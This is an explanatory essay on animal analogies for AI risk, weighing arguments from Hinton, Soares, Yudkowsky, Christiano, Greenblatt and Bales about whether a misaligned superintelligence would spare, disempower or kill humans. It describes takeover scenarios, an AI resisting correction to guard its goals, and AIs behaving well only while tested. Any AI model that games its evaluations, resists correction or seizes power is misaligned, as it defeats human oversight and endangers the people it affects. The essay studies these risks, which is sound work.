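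Harrison Dupré attacks the idea of a maternal instinct itself. Many women don't bond with their babies at once, she writes, and research suggests that parents often learn this attachment over time. Hinton acknowledged in his talk that social pressure also plays a part. Her criticism may even help his case, since a machine has a better chance of acquiring care if care can be learned. Chatbots have been trained on a great deal of writing about parenthood, but they may learn from it how to sound like a loving parent rather than how to care.

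In nature, parental care can respond to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown her eggs out of the nest, because its begging triggers her urge to feed it. An AI trained to make people smile or to win their approval might similarly pursue these signs of welfare without making people better off.

Hinton argues that an AI that cared about us would refuse to delete its caring, even if it could rewrite its own program. In Tenerife, he compared such an AI to a mother who may wish she could sleep when her child cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her because she knows the child would suffer. This is a good argument, but an AI with any other goal would protect that goal just as carefully, so developers would have to get the caring right before the system became able to resist correction.

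They would also have to check whether they had succeeded. Hinton warned in the same talk of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. An AI that notices it is being tested may behave well until the test is over. A machine that had only learned to act like a devoted mother would pass the same tests as one that was devoted.

He expects *most* caring AIs to keep their maternal instinct, so some might lose it. In Toronto he said that only caring AIs could protect us from the rogue ones. The caring AIs would then need to be at least as powerful as the rogue ones, and somebody would have to build them in time. He doubts that the companies are trying. HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* quotes him as saying that their race for intelligence will lead to beings that won't be kind to us. He also compared training an AI to bringing up a child, which makes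 humans the parents, and asked whether you would teach your child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

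## How humans treat other species and what slight concern would spare

The mother in Hinton's analogy cares about her baby more than almost anything else. Much of the argument over whether people would survive a misaligned superintelligence is about a machine that cares about them only slightly, or not at all. Humans care that little about most other species, and the results differ a great deal between ants, gorillas and birds.

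### Ants, gorillas and vanished birds

In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants live on Earth, or about 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined. The estimate scales up counts from a small sample, about 26,800 square metres of leaf litter (less than four football pitches), to whole regions of the planet (Fayle and Klimes 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*).

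In a separate study, *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) put the dry weight of all soil arthropods, which include insects and mites, at about 200 million tonnes. Ants make up about a tenth of that, or 20 million tonnes. This is fairly close to the roughly 24 million tonnes implied by Schultheiss's carbon figure, since carbon is about half of an animal's dry weight.

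A reservoir that drowned a billion ants would kill about one in 20 million of the world's ants, and flooding a single anthill, as in Hawking's example, would come nowhere near wiping them out. Ants survive because they are small, breed quickly, and can live on land that people are using for something else, and human concern has very little to do with it.

Gorillas need large forests and breed slowly. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List classifies three of the four subspecies as critically endangered, the category just before extinct in the wild.

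| Subspecies | Estimated number in the wild | Red List status |
|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | about 316,000 (2018) | Critically Endangered |
| Grauer's gorilla | about 6,800 (2021) | Critically Endangered |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 (counts from 2015 to 2018) | Endangered |
| Cross River gorilla | 250 to 300 | Critically Endangered |

The western lowland gorilla is still fairly numerous, but Samantha Strindberg and colleagues found in 2018 that its numbers were falling by 2.7% a year, which would halve them in about 25 years. Grauer's gorillas, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, numbered about 16,900 before wars began there in the 1990s. The wars were not about the gorillas, but armed groups and miners hunted them for meat.

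The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 by 2016. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) found that the population there grew by 4.1% a year where rangers followed the gorillas every day and vets treated them, but shrank by 0.7% a year where they got only ordinary protection. At those rates, the first group would double in 17 years and the second would halve in about a century.

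This is good evidence that care can save a species, though the motives are partly financial, since tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 to spend an hour with gorillas. Intelligence doesn't explain who gets protected. When Uganda made the Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa people who had lived there but let the gorillas stay.

Many species had no such protectors. Rob Cooke and colleagues (2023) estimated that humans have driven about 1,430 bird species to extinction over the past 130,000 years, roughly 12% of all bird species. More than half of these have never been discovered, so the total depends on a statistical model. Most of the lost species lived on islands, where settlers hunted, cleared forest and brought rats and cats.

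Some of these birds could have been saved with very little effort. In the 1890s New Zealand built a lighthouse on Stephens Island, the last home of a small flightless wren. Cats arrived with the keepers, and within a few years the wren was extinct. Keeping cats off the island would have been enough to save it, but nobody did so in time, even though collectors were already paying high prices for the birds' skins.

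In a conflict over land and energy, people would be more like gorillas than ants, because people are large enough that a machine could hardly rebuild the planet without noticing them.

### The price of sparing everybody

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) partly in answer to Grace's essay on trading with ants. He considers a powerful AI that is completely indifferent to people, and rejects the common hope that it would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system holds far more energy. The AI could take both, he argues, and anything is worth taking if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything on it.

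He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them seems easier than guarding against this forever. Some object that people still keep horses. He replies that horses are still around, despite the car, because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too. But Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

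Paul Christiano replied underneath. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to treating those deaths as nearly certain. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Since an AI would lose so little by sparing people, he argued, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

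The shares are easy to check. Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*² out of a sphere of area 4π*d*² around the Sun, where *d* is its distance from the Sun. The share of sunlight it receives is therefore

(*R*/2*d*)² = (6,400 km / 300,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

For the delay, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe we could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Yudkowsky supplies the smallest figure. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. (Growing their food would take at least a hundred times as much, because plants waste most of the light they receive.)

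| What the AI would give up | Share of its resources |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| A month's delay in spreading through space | 1 in 60 billion of what it could reach |
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | 1 in 480 trillion of the Sun's output |

Somebody who earned $50,000 a year and gave away the first of these shares would give one cent about every 440 years. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

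Spending on conservation supports Christiano's argument. A 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and others estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion a year on protecting nature, more than a million times a billionth of its income. Some of that protects farms and water supplies and has little to do with kindness, but humans evidently care about other species far more than his argument requires of an AI.

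Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up little by sparing humans, but denies that this makes us safer. He points out that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and still would not hand over $77, because giving money away depends almost entirely on wanting to, not on being rich. Even if Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of randomly chosen things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. In the terms of Hawking's dam, the builder's sacrifice *C* is almost nothing, but a builder whose *w* is exactly zero still floods the valley.

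So the dispute is about whether *w* would be zero. Humans would have built the AI, and it would have learned from them and dealt with them from the start, so they would not be a random item on its list. Christiano thinks there are many ways for a mind with messy preferences to end up caring slightly about such beings. Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness came from peculiarities of our evolution that machine training won't reproduce. We know of only one species capable of this kind of kindness, so it is hard to say how peculiar that kindness is.

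### Concern that something else could satisfy

Even an AI with some regard for humans might not keep them as they are. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans". But he compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and then change it to end the suffering of wild animals, or to suit their own taste. An AI that treated humans similarly might build what he calls a facsimile of humanity, which he doesn't count as sparing humans.

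Dogs illustrate his worry quite well. People have been fond of dogs for thousands of years, and there are now several hundred million of them, compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. But people have mostly given their affection to an animal they reshaped to please themselves, including the pug, which often struggles to breathe. Knowing in advance that humans would love the descendants of wolves might have given a misleading idea of what would happen to them.

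Christiano answered in a related exchange that ordinary kindness doesn't work this way. If people tried to help a weaker species and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. They could see that the creatures didn't want to be killed without having a complete theory of what the creatures wanted. Humans could also tell an AI what they objected to, which wolves can't do with humans.

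Soares doubted it would be so simple. Creatures with confused preferences might agree to each step of a change and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved him a little towards the view that a misaligned AI might warp existing people instead of killing them.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested a motive that a facsimile could not satisfy. An AI that had learned from human culture might respect people's boundaries without being fond of them, as a man can dislike his neighbour and still not move into his house. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone because they were already there, but would not want to create humans if there were none. This seems a more promising kind of slight concern than affection, since replacing people with something nicer would violate their boundaries. It is unclear whether training would produce this respect, and people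 have often ignored the boundaries of those too weak to defend them.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt addressed the dispute in autumn 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and estimates how many people would then die. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because somebody else, such as aliens they met later, would pay them to. He puts the chance that a slight motive would fail anyway at about 20%. The chance that it exists and works is then

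0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70%. A slight motive might fail because the AIs were in a hurry, or were racing one another and could not afford even a small delay. They might also simply never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny, cheap aims unrelated to their main work, which is a fair description of what happened to the wren on Stephens Island. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might do better.

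After allowing for stronger motives, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, which gives a total of around 25%. If humanity survived, he would still expect about 35% of people to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

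Many of these deaths do not depend on indifference. Christiano likewise thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was war between AI systems, with each grabbing whatever helped it win. Grauer's gorillas are a closer parallel than Hawking's ants because many of them died while humans were fighting one another.

The total depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes agreed with the reasoning but put the chance that AIs would have even a slight motive at no more than 10% to 15%, with most of that coming from the hope of trade with aliens. With 15% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and works falls from 68% to 12%. Both estimates are judgements, since no experiment has measured this chance.

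Another objection, from a LessWrong commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless he wants variety or gets tired of peaches. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible, and valued each one equally, would spare us only if it valued humanity more than a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

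Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant caring enough to give up a billionth of one's resources, so his 85% figure already accounts for the objection. He conceded that an AI concerned only with how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour the humans already using some of it. But he argued that people aren't like this, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The objection still has some force, because the tiny share of resources needed to spare humans is reassuring only about minds that think in proportions, or that treat killing as something to avoid rather than as one more loss to weigh against gains.

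### Whether unequal species usually leave each other alone

A more optimistic argument is that, in nature as a whole, creatures with different goals and very unequal power seldom fight until one side is gone. Some cooperate. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave their young alone, and Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among the monkeys but only 25% on their own. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, because keeping away is less trouble than fighting. Most have nothing to do with each other, like people and nearly all plankton. People who make this argument expect a misaligned AI to do some mixture of working with us, keeping away from us and ignoring us.

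They argue that such comparisons still apply to a superintelligence, however powerful it is. They see no reason why greater ability should favour destruction, because it would make humans easier to avoid or cooperate with as well as easier to destroy.

The argument is useful because people often choose one alarming animal as their comparison. But it counts pairs of species, and most pairs never compete for anything. Our peaceful relationship with a deep-sea worm is weak evidence about a machine that competes with us for the land under our cities. The count also omits pairs in which one species has already exterminated the other.

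The history of blue whales shows that greater human ability can lead people to harm a species or to spare it. For most of history, people left blue whales alone because no rowing boat could catch one. Then whalers got steam-powered ships and explosive harpoons. Trevor Branch and colleagues (2004) estimated that the Antarctic population fell from about 239,000 to about 360 by 1973. Kerosene had already replaced whale oil in lamps, but manufacturers found new uses for the oil in margarine and soap. International protection later allowed the whales to begin a slow recovery. The number of options people had mattered less than what they wanted from the whales.

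Some supporters of the argument also count domestication as a peaceful outcome, and point to pet cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. That may be right about cats, but it is a low standard for humans, who might want more from the future than a secure food supply.

### Surviving without a say

A superintelligence that gained enormous power and spared everyone might or might not leave people with less control over their lives. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, argues that most discussion has tried to show that AI could become powerful and has neglected whether this would leave humans powerless. Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* somebody else. A person under someone else's illegitimate power is worse off by definition, but someone can gain power to do things without making others worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may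 become rich and influential, and her patients gain years of life in which to do what they want.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, and it doesn't directly imply that AIs would take power away from us. Bales thinks people who draw that inference directly are using "power" in two senses.

An AI might want power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But it would have to be strong enough to get this power, yet not so strong that it had no need of their labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Even within it, peaceful trade might be safer for the AI than force, since humans could retaliate with the help of other AIs.

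An AI could also leave people powerless just by taking what they need, as locusts strip a field without ruling the farmer. This would require an AI whose goals extend over vast stretches of space and time and are never satisfied, though it wouldn't require a Goldilocks zone. Bales considers the case for expecting such AIs speculative, but grants that the argument for human disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true.

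Bales separates three kinds of loss:

- *Domination* is being under somebody's illegitimate power.
- *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life from day to day.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation is going.

A gorilla can survive, and even live well, without controlling her future. A mountain gorilla in Bwindi feeds, mates and raises her young much as her ancestors did, so she has kept most of what makes a good life for a gorilla, but people still decide the park's future. A gorilla in a zoo survives with regular food and medical treatment, but she can't even choose where to spend the afternoon. The Red List figures record a success for mountain gorillas, but they don't measure how much control the gorillas have over their future.

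Greenblatt's numbers have the same limit. He counts people as survivors even if an AI keeps them in a shelter while it boils the oceans. Preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive, though he thinks the AI could probably do it with less than a billionth of its resources.

In Bales's mildest case, humans keep Earth and run it well, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might allow this because they cared slightly about us, or because we had weapons that made Earth too dangerous to take. These humans would be free in their daily lives but would have no say in nearly everything that happened from then on. Bales leaves open whether they would count as disempowered.

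Soares considers the loss of that larger future the main disaster, and admits he hasn't thought much about whether a few humans would live on in something like an alien zoo. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. The commenter argued that people shouldn't warn that everyone will die unless it's true, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he does expect people to die in the ordinary sense. Christiano, who thinks it could go either way, said the exact probability made little difference to how much he worried, because a 10% chance of billions of deaths was already unacceptable.

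## How the use of the comparisons has shifted

Soares could clarify what he meant when a commenter misunderstood him. Hawking couldn't do this for most people who read about his anthill comparison, because they found it in news reports, some of which changed his meaning.

### Hawking in the headlines

The Independent's headline in October 2015 was that AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever as humans will be like ants". Hawking had used the ants to make a point about motive, and had asked people not to put humanity in the ants' position. The headline turned his request into a forecast and gave the machine's cleverness as the reason. Anyone who read only the headline would think the ants showed how stupid humans would be by comparison, a point Hawking had made with snails in a remark quoted later in the article.

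The article also says such machines might kill us "by accident". That phrase suggests a mistake, but Hawking's dam builder does what he set out to do.

In *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI “Incompetence”*, an article for the technology site eTeknix, Allen correctly quotes Hawking as saying that the risk "isn't malice but competence". But in the headline Hawking fears incompetence, which is roughly the opinion of the teacher he was correcting. Allen tries to reconcile the two by concluding that we need a middle ground between too little competence and too much, though Hawking had not complained of too little.

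### Gorillas, from control to survival

In 2019 Russell used gorillas to ask whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy. In a February 2024 essay, Edoardo Campanella, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used them to describe a loss of importance. He wrote that the gorillas' ancestors had produced a species whose evolution "implied their own marginalization". This is a milder fate than the one Russell feared, because a marginal group may still run its own affairs.

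In the full text, which the Taipei Times reprinted, Campanella goes on to argue that AI will use human language and symbols to build a culture of its own, ending the "intellectual monopoly" behind human supremacy. He then says that superintelligence could, at worst, end human civilisation, and here he switches his comparison from gorillas to an alien invasion. He finishes by urging people to protect their autonomy even more than their supremacy. Readers could therefore take the essay as a warning about status, control or survival.

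Russell's use of the gorilla comparison moved a little closer to survival in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an interview on The Diary Of A CEO published on 4 December 2025. According to TeamDay's unsigned summary, *Stuart Russell*, he said that gorillas have no say in their continued existence. He had written much the same in his book, but the summary then lists estimates of the risk of human extinction, including 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 30% from Musk. Next to those figures, the gorilla comparison looks like a forecast that humans will die out. The figures aren't based on what happened to gorillas, which still exist. The Stephens Island wren, which is extinct, would illustrate extinction better.

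The second species argument has varied in the same way, even within one organisation. A page on the AI Impacts wiki, last changed on 9 August 2024, introduces it as an analogy with the existential risk that humans pose to other species, then concludes that humans will lose control over the future. Four days later, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* stated the conclusion as "AI will dominate humans". It also listed a new objection, that powerful countries today control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is a reasonable reply to a prediction of extinction but hardly to one of domination, since colonial powers dominated their colonies, often for generations.

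### Ants that are worthless, mute or ignored

Hawking assumed that the ants' welfare didn't matter. By January 2023, when Grace wrote about trade, people were also using ants to argue that humans would have nothing to offer a powerful AI. These claims are different, because a farmer who doesn't care about his hens' welfare still has a use for them. Grace replied that the real obstacle to trade with ants is that we can't talk to them, which turned the ant comparison into one about failed communication.

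Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, takes this further. He imagines humans whom ants have somehow managed to align with their own interests, and writes these humans' memoirs:

- In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction. When a disease strikes, they have no idea what to do, because the ants only ever wanted help with tasks that ants understand.
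- In another, the humans may act as they please. Since killing anteaters is what satisfies them, they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late.
- In a third, the humans may only give information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection, and a fungus kills the ants.
- In the last, a council of humans argues about what the ants would want if they understood physics.

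The humans in these memoirs are devoted to the ants, so their motive is the reverse of the one in Hawking's story. Conitzer assumes that people can solve the technical problem of alignment. The trouble comes entirely from the size of the gap in intelligence, because the ants can't give sensible instructions about options they can't conceive of.

Conitzer's argument is more compatible with Grace's than it first appears. She was thinking of simple bargains, and the ants in his scenario can follow messages of about that difficulty, but he asks whether they could direct everything the humans do. He also suspects that many people who propose ways to align superintelligence are not picturing a machine as far above us as we are above ants.

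World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) uses ants for a much less frightening story. Its machine considers us about as important as we consider ants, "a mild annoyance at worst", so it ignores us and withdraws to work on its own projects. It is as indifferent as Hawking's dam builder, but it doesn't need anything we have.

### Chimpanzees as guards and as rivals

Yudkowsky's diagram used the chimpanzee to show the size of a gap in intelligence. In a 2015 passage about control, quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans foresee threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence would. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) used chimpanzees to explain where human power came from, crediting "intelligence, learning, and coordination" rather than strength. Flam's *AI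 Thinks It’s Smart. Chimps May Beg to Differ* (2025) brought up chimpanzees while questioning whether people understand intelligence well enough to make such comparisons.

### Horses, ants and pets in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In an interview with Clearer Thinking about the book, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He makes the same claim about motive as Hawking, but doesn't use the ant comparison and adds a prediction of death.

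*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humans with horses, which people fed and looked after while they needed them for transport, according to a course summary from Bucknell University. On the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* reports that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The same fall among eight billion people would leave fewer than 1.6 billion, which Yudkowsky and Soares say would be the worst thing in human history. They add that the horse population would have fallen further if people could have bought cheaper, more lovable artificial horses.

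Some horses survived, so the comparison supports a forecast of enormous loss, but not of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast of extinction on their claims that a superintelligence would have no use for humans and would be unlikely to care about them. The history of horses can't support those claims.

In the same month, an interviewer for the German newspaper Die Welt brought up Yudkowsky's ant comparison with Altman, as a video on Dailymotion shows. Altman answered that Sutskever had once hoped AGI would treat humanity like "a loving parent". He found this beautiful, but thought that even asking how AGI would treat us was anthropomorphic. He expected AI to be an enormously capable tool that, even without intentions, might have side effects nobody understood. Then he said, "I don't think it'll treat humans like ants."

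Altman rejected the comparison but accepted Hawking's point that AI could harm humans as a side effect, as happens to the ants in Hawking's example. His own picture of AI had also changed. He had earlier written about two species that both want to be dominant, but now he described AI as a tool, which has no ambition. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Superintelligence by 2030, Warns of Job Disruptions* changed the meaning again, reporting that he had dismissed the idea that superintelligence would make humans "irrelevant".

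A January lecture at Gresham College (2026) compared people to pets to explore what sort of dependence on AI they would accept. In a "Dog AI Life", the system orders the groceries and spots illnesses before symptoms appear, and people gradually stop providing for themselves. In a "Cat AI Life", it helps without supervising, and people can still refuse. Birds are safe in cages too small for what they can do, and fish stay healthy only while their keeper is kind and competent. The lecture's question is how much choice we would have left, assuming that the machine cares for us or at least behaves as if it did.

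| Date | Speaker | Animal | Claim made | Claim a hearer may take from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Hawking | Ant | A machine can harm us without malice | We will be as stupid as ants beside it |
| 2015 | Bostrom | Chimpanzee | A superintelligence would foresee attempts to stop it | Nobody can switch off any AI |
| 2019 | Russell | Gorilla | We may lose supremacy and autonomy | We will nearly die out |
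| January 2023 | Grace | Ant | We don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them | AI will have no use for us |
| May 2023 | Clearer Thinking | Chimpanzee | Human power comes from intelligence, learning and coordination | The most intelligent species always rules |
| February 2024 | Campanella | Gorilla | Our creation may marginalise us | Our civilisation will end |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Horse | We survive only if we are useful or cared about | Some of us will survive, as some horses did |
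| September 2025 | Altman | Ant | AI will be a tool that people can align | AI will not harm us |
| October 2025 | World of Weird Things | Ant | A machine might ignore us and withdraw | Indifference is safe |
| December 2025 | Russell | Gorilla | We may have no say in our continued existence | We will go extinct |
| January 2026 | Gresham College | Pets | Good care can leave us dependent | AI will look after us |
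| 2026 | Conitzer | Ant | Our concepts may be too limited to direct it | It will not care what we want |

### Whether the comparisons persuade people

No sound experiment seems to have tested whether animal comparisons persuade people. The closest is a set of polls that Grace and her colleague Nathan Young described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* in September 2024. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave the estimate again.

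In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. The second species argument ranked in the middle. Estimates moved further after people read arguments about human activity getting out of hand, such as one about AI helping people develop catastrophic weapons and other tools. The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it mentioned a 5% risk and many people started with a higher figure.

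The control among the eleven arguments was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Either they were judging whether it was true rather than whether it showed any danger, or the ratings were mostly noise.

The groups were also too small to rank the arguments. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument, and the difference between 20% and 15% is about two people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two arguments, they would have needed about 900 readers for each.

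Small changes in the design had large effects. In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. They fairly describe the work as "small and scrappy". Their question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers which outcome people thought the second species argument predicted.

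*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

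The median moved up by only one range, but the change sounds big because the ranges were broad. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The survey measured the effect of the whole evening, so it can't show what any comparison contributed.

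A better experiment would give people the same argument with an ant, with a gorilla and with no animal. It could adapt the design described in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answer questions and do a short writing task both before and after reading about AI risk. If the task asked people to explain the argument in their own words, researchers could see whether they had taken it as a claim about motive, intelligence or who would be in charge.

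### An ant sentence rewritten

Altman's "I don't think it'll treat humans like ants" could deny that AI will disregard us, that it will be far more capable than us, or that it will have us in its power. He said enough elsewhere in the interview to separate these claims. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models able to "do things that we ourselves cannot do". With that and his remarks about tools, his sentence becomes three:

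- Motive: AI will be a tool with no feelings about people, but it may harm them as a side effect of what somebody asks it to do.
- Gap: By 2030 it will very probably do things that no human can.
- Power: People will still be in charge of it, because they are able to align it with human values.

Altman's view of motive is close to Hawking's, and he expects a large gap in at least some abilities. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about power. In the interview he supported his view on power by saying "we get to align this tool", which means that people have the opportunity to do it, not that they know how. A critic who replied that an ant understands very little would be arguing about the gap in abilities, where Altman already agrees with much of the critic's case.
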